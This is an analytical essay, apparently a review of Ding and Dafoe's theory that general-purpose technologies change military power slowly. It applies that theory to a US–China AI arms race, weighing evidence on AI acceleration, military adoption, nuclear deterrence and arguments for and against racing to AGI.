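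The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that additional research labour, much of it from AI, has already roughly doubled the pace of that research, though a shortage of computing power may still limit the effect. AI research is easier to speed up than military change because researchers can run many of their experiments on a computer, while an army has to test equipment in the field and retrain thousands of people. AI might help to draft a new doctrine in an afternoon, but brigades would still have to practise it, and software cannot make up for a shortage of batteries or rare earth minerals.

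Technical progress in AI has probably accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

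The jump may partly reflect problems at OpenAI. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. But there is other evidence of acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong signs of it on three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

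Tests on real work give less dramatic results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at their own research group do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether an employer would accept the work.

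Neither kind of evidence measures military adoption. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text and leaves out the later training that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. The loss would fall just as fast if no army used the models. The office tests are closer to practice, but they measure whether a model can do a civilian researcher's job, not whether an organisation has rearranged its work to use it. Evidence of military adoption would include how many units have a tool, how many people have trained with it, and whether commanders plan operations around it. Faster progress makes adoption more worthwhile, and more reliable models would remove some of the technical barriers, but the warship captain's hesitation in 2024 also had to do with trust and training.

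War is probably the strongest reason to expect faster adoption. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system; it now takes as little as two weeks. Its leaders at first resisted small piloted drones because they seemed crude, but accepted them when the alternative was losing territory. In the United States, a small company won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

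Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would quickly overcome most political opposition and much of the bureaucracy, and more gradually wear down cultural resistance. Manufacturing and integration would remain difficult. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. Although the aircraft was decades old and well proven, the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently.

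War also pushes militaries towards technology that already works. After more than four years of fighting for national survival, Ukraine has enormous numbers of piloted drones but has not deployed fully autonomous ones at scale, because people still outperform the available systems. The 75 years that Ding and Dafoe count from the dynamo to electricity's wide military use include all of the First World War and part of the Second, so if war speeds adoption, the process would have taken even longer in peacetime.

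## What the argument means for an AI arms race

Ding and Dafoe mention an "AI arms race" only once in the published article, in a footnote. They give it as an example of the habit of treating AI as a narrow technology, and refer to "Beyond the AI arms race", an essay Ding co-wrote in 2018. They do not discuss whether the United States and China should race to build more advanced AI, so readers must infer most of what the theory means for such a race. Applying the theory this way is natural because the usual case for racing depends on how quickly a new technology changes military power and how long the leader stays ahead.

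### The case for racing

People who favour a race usually reason like this:

1. AI will cross a threshold, usually AGI or the superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that might follow it.
2. The first country to cross it will soon gain a large military lead.
3. Its rivals will not be able to catch up in time.
4. A country should therefore put speed at the frontier of AI research first.

The prize in an AI arms race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one country to dominate all its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments that AI could provide such a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once AI systems can do AI research, they might make a decade of progress in a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would transform weapons soon afterwards. A lead of one to three years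 could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead might even overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by helping the leading country find submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also think that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, but they don't conclude that a state should race for it. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to success.

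Ding and Dafoe leave open whether a threshold exists. They disagree that a breakthrough would soon bring a large military lead, because on their theory armed forces would still have to retrain and reorganise, and the largest effects might not arrive until the 2050s. RAND political scientist Karl Mueller makes a similar but milder assumption in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumes that major economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to integrate it widely.

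A slow change gives rivals time to respond, but Ding and Dafoe argue that countries that are behind do not inevitably catch up. In their theory, a country can gain a lasting lead through a broad industry and workforce rather than by reaching a breakthrough first. A country could therefore build AGI first and still end up behind its rivals.

Aschenbrenner could reply that AGI would do much of the adapting itself. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, explains in the same collection why that might not be enough. If AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to make thousands of small decisions to build the factories, and thousands more to turn the drones into a working part of an armed force. Those people have conflicting interests and know things that they don't share. This is a good argument about human organisations, but it is weaker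 for a force made up mostly of robots, which nobody would need to persuade, although somebody or something would still have to build them. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much of a country's military power would still rely on human organisations after AGI.

### Would AI narrow the gaps between armed forces?

Ding and Dafoe directly disagree with two scholars who expected a levelling effect, in which a technology spreads quickly to countries that are behind and narrows the military gap. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that a technology's political effects depend partly on how far the public sector drives its development. Governments pay for "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which have high fixed costs. Private firms drive general-purpose technologies, which usually have lower fixed costs, so Drezner expected these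 technologies to do more to level the balance of power.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, reached a similar conclusion about one possible future for AI. If military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones, companies in many countries will have commercial reasons to copy them. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes much less. Any first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of getting a capability before rivals do, would then be small.

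Horowitz also described a second possibility, in which the most important military uses have no civilian equivalent. His main example is software that coordinates a whole battle. Even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, needs extra protection against hacking and deception in war. In that case, early adopters could keep their lead, and only a few powers, such as the United States, China and Russia, would be serious competitors. The cost of computing could also limit competition to the richest countries, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote.

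The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz mainly asks how soon a second country can get hold of a capability, whereas Ding and Dafoe ask how well its armed forces can use the technology in all its forms. An army might copy an image-recognition model in a week but lack the engineers to connect it to its drones, maps and radios. Drezner's claim is comparative, so general-purpose technologies could narrow the gaps between countries more than space programmes do and still leave large ones. Britain and Russia before 1917 are only one pair of countries, so they cannot show which effect is usually stronger.

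One of Horowitz's examples is hard to square with a theory that puts so much weight on industry. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies overtook the British because they saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield. Ding and Dafoe can allow for this case, since carriers are not a general-purpose technology, but it shows that an industrial power can invent something and still fall behind because of how its officers think.

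Ding and Dafoe think that for AI, too, a broad supply of engineers matters more to a military than star researchers or the most advanced models. Engineers adapt general models to particular military jobs. If they are right, a government that spends heavily on one leading laboratory and neglects ordinary technical training has its priorities wrong.

This is plausible, since Ukraine's engineers spend hours fitting AI software to each type of drone. But the article's only source for the claim about AI is a 2020 commentary on recruitment. Progress in AI could also weaken the claim. If models take over most of the adapting, a country with the best models and enough chips to run them might need far fewer engineers, and being at the frontier would matter more than Ding and Dafoe suppose.

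### The United States and China

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's frontier models roughly two to three months behind America's, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Some of the leading Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi series, are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

A gap of two or three months hardly matters if AI takes decades to change military power. It is also much shorter than the one-to-three-year lead Aschenbrenner had in mind, although a small lead could grow if AI began to speed up AI research. Because anyone can download Kimi, other countries' armed forces can have a model close to the frontier. So far, Horowitz looks right that the algorithms would spread quickly. Ding and Dafoe ask whether those armed forces can make good use of such models, which cannot be learned by comparing the models themselves.

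It is hard to say whether the United States or China has the stronger industrial base. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. But he thinks China could gain ground in spreading cheaper models abroad and in putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. The Chinese government wants AI to be widely used across industries by 2027, according to *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Better factories can make more weapons, so on Ding and Dafoe's theory a Chinese lead in industrial robots could add more to military power than an American lead in chatbots.

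A strong civilian technology sector helps a country's military only if the two are well connected. Ding and Dafoe describe the links between China's military and its civilian information technology sector as weak, but their source is a book from 2013, so it is a poor guide to China's AI companies today. Their claim that Russia's civilian AI industry is far behind is better supported. Their theory therefore implies fairly clearly that Russia is at a disadvantage, but it does not clearly predict whether America or China will gain more.

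In December 2024, Ding told EIG's podcast *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that China was "still very much a fast follower". Chinese and American models have converged since then. Following closely may also suit China. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy what they can, and try to put it to better use.

### Could a single use of AI be decisive?

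A theory about the combined effect of many uses of a technology can miss the importance of a single use, as the value of radio intelligence in the First World War suggests. Dafoe gave a much more serious example in a 2018 interview with the *80,000 Hours* podcast, where he said that AI might help a country detect submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Countries rely on these submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one country could find all of its rival's submarines, it would matter little whether the rest of its own armed forces had adapted to AI.

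Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that this would work. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could deploy decoys, or keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a country could smuggle a nuclear weapon into its enemy's territory.

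If Fearon is right, a country that wins the race to AGI still cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He points out that North Korea's population is only 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. This is a stronger objection than Ding and Dafoe's to the idea that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, because it would hold even if armed forces adopted AI immediately.

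Nuclear weapons limit the importance of Ding and Dafoe's theory. Fearon suggests that AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than anyone else's, which is very close to Ding and Dafoe's claim about industrial productivity. But he adds that even such an industry would give a country little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed state. Ding and Dafoe's evidence comes almost entirely from before 1945, when a stronger industrial power could hope to conquer a weaker one. In a rivalry between nuclear powers today, a better industrial base would matter mainly in limited wars and in conflicts involving countries without nuclear weapons.

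Limited wars can still be important. Fearon says that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command networks could greatly help conventional forces in the short run, though he does not know whether this is realistic. These are reasons to develop and defend against particular applications quickly, but they are much weaker reasons to race to AGI.

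### Racing out of fear

Governments may race to develop AI even if winning would not give them a decisive advantage. Mueller argues that for deterrence, the rate of progress towards AGI matters less than what leaders believe about it. A government that expected a rival to gain an unbeatable lead might attack the rival's data centres, sabotage its chip factories or assassinate its researchers. Leaders would have less reason to panic if they believed Ding and Dafoe's theory, but its truth alone would not reassure them.

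Some people also stand to gain from promoting the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for policies such as military partnerships and lighter regulation.

Slow change would not necessarily make rivalry calmer. Horowitz expected AI to create a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the others, whether the technology spread quickly or slowly. If it spreads slowly, countries will fear a lead they cannot copy, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to race to keep up. Progress in AI is much harder for rivals to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so each side is likely to assume the worst.

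Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far their rivals have got. If she is right, a change that took until the 2050s could be more dangerous than a fast one. Miles Brundage, who runs an institute for verifying and evaluating AI, disagrees with her about speed because he thinks competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is still a good reason not to assume that a slow change would be safe.

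A contest over industry could also be bitter. If skilled workers, factories and chips determine who gains most from AI, governments have more things to subsidise, withhold from each other and steal. Horowitz's historical precedent is not reassuring. He compares competition in AI to the contest between Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

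AI's wide range of uses, which makes it a general-purpose technology, also makes it hard to limit through arms control treaties. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often almost identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones.

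Finally, Ding and Dafoe's argument depends on a delay before AI changes military power, and rivalry or belief in a race could shorten that delay. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated and competition between states is stronger. In a 2025 interview, Dafoe similarly argued that competition forces states to adopt useful technologies whether they want to or not. Both points are compatible with the article, since a country under great pressure to adopt a technology can still take decades to use it well.

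### Responses and parallel arguments

Few published works critique "Engines of Power" directly. The journal's editor, Jason Ralph, interviewed Ding about it for the British International Studies Association's *EJIS conversations* series. Kreps and colleagues cite it. Steckler's study of autonomous drones explains why adoption is slow, but does not test whether a strong civilian industry gives an armed force a lasting advantage.

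Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), makes a similar argument about economic power. EIG summarises part of it as the claim that being the first country to develop a new technology matters less than people think. Spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy matters more. The book strengthens the case that diffusion decides which economies grow fastest, but it does not show that armies behave like economies, the weaker part of the military theory.

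Several writers have independently reached similar conclusions about AI. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* also uses the history of electricity, noting that power outlets reached most homes well over a century after Alessandro Volta's battery of 1799. It adds that a German engineer invented the combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because of its production methods, not its engines. The essay concludes that the United States should treat AI as a marathon and concentrate on adoption. It also relied on the shortcomings of models in 2025, such as shallow reasoning. That part has aged badly now that progress has accelerated, but the historical argument doesn't depend on it.

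Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further, arguing that the supposed race is not worth running. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, takes AI seriously but doubts that it will bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the competition has no clear end point.

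These writers support the inference that a country should not stake everything on reaching AGI first. They do not independently confirm Ding and Dafoe's theory, since most of them offer historical analogies or judgements about current policy rather than new evidence on how armed forces change. The analogies also have limits. Asia Society points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, which suggests that rivals copy even the most closely guarded technologies. But people who believe in decisive strategic advantage expect a superintelligence to do far more in four years than the United States could with its few early atomic bombs.
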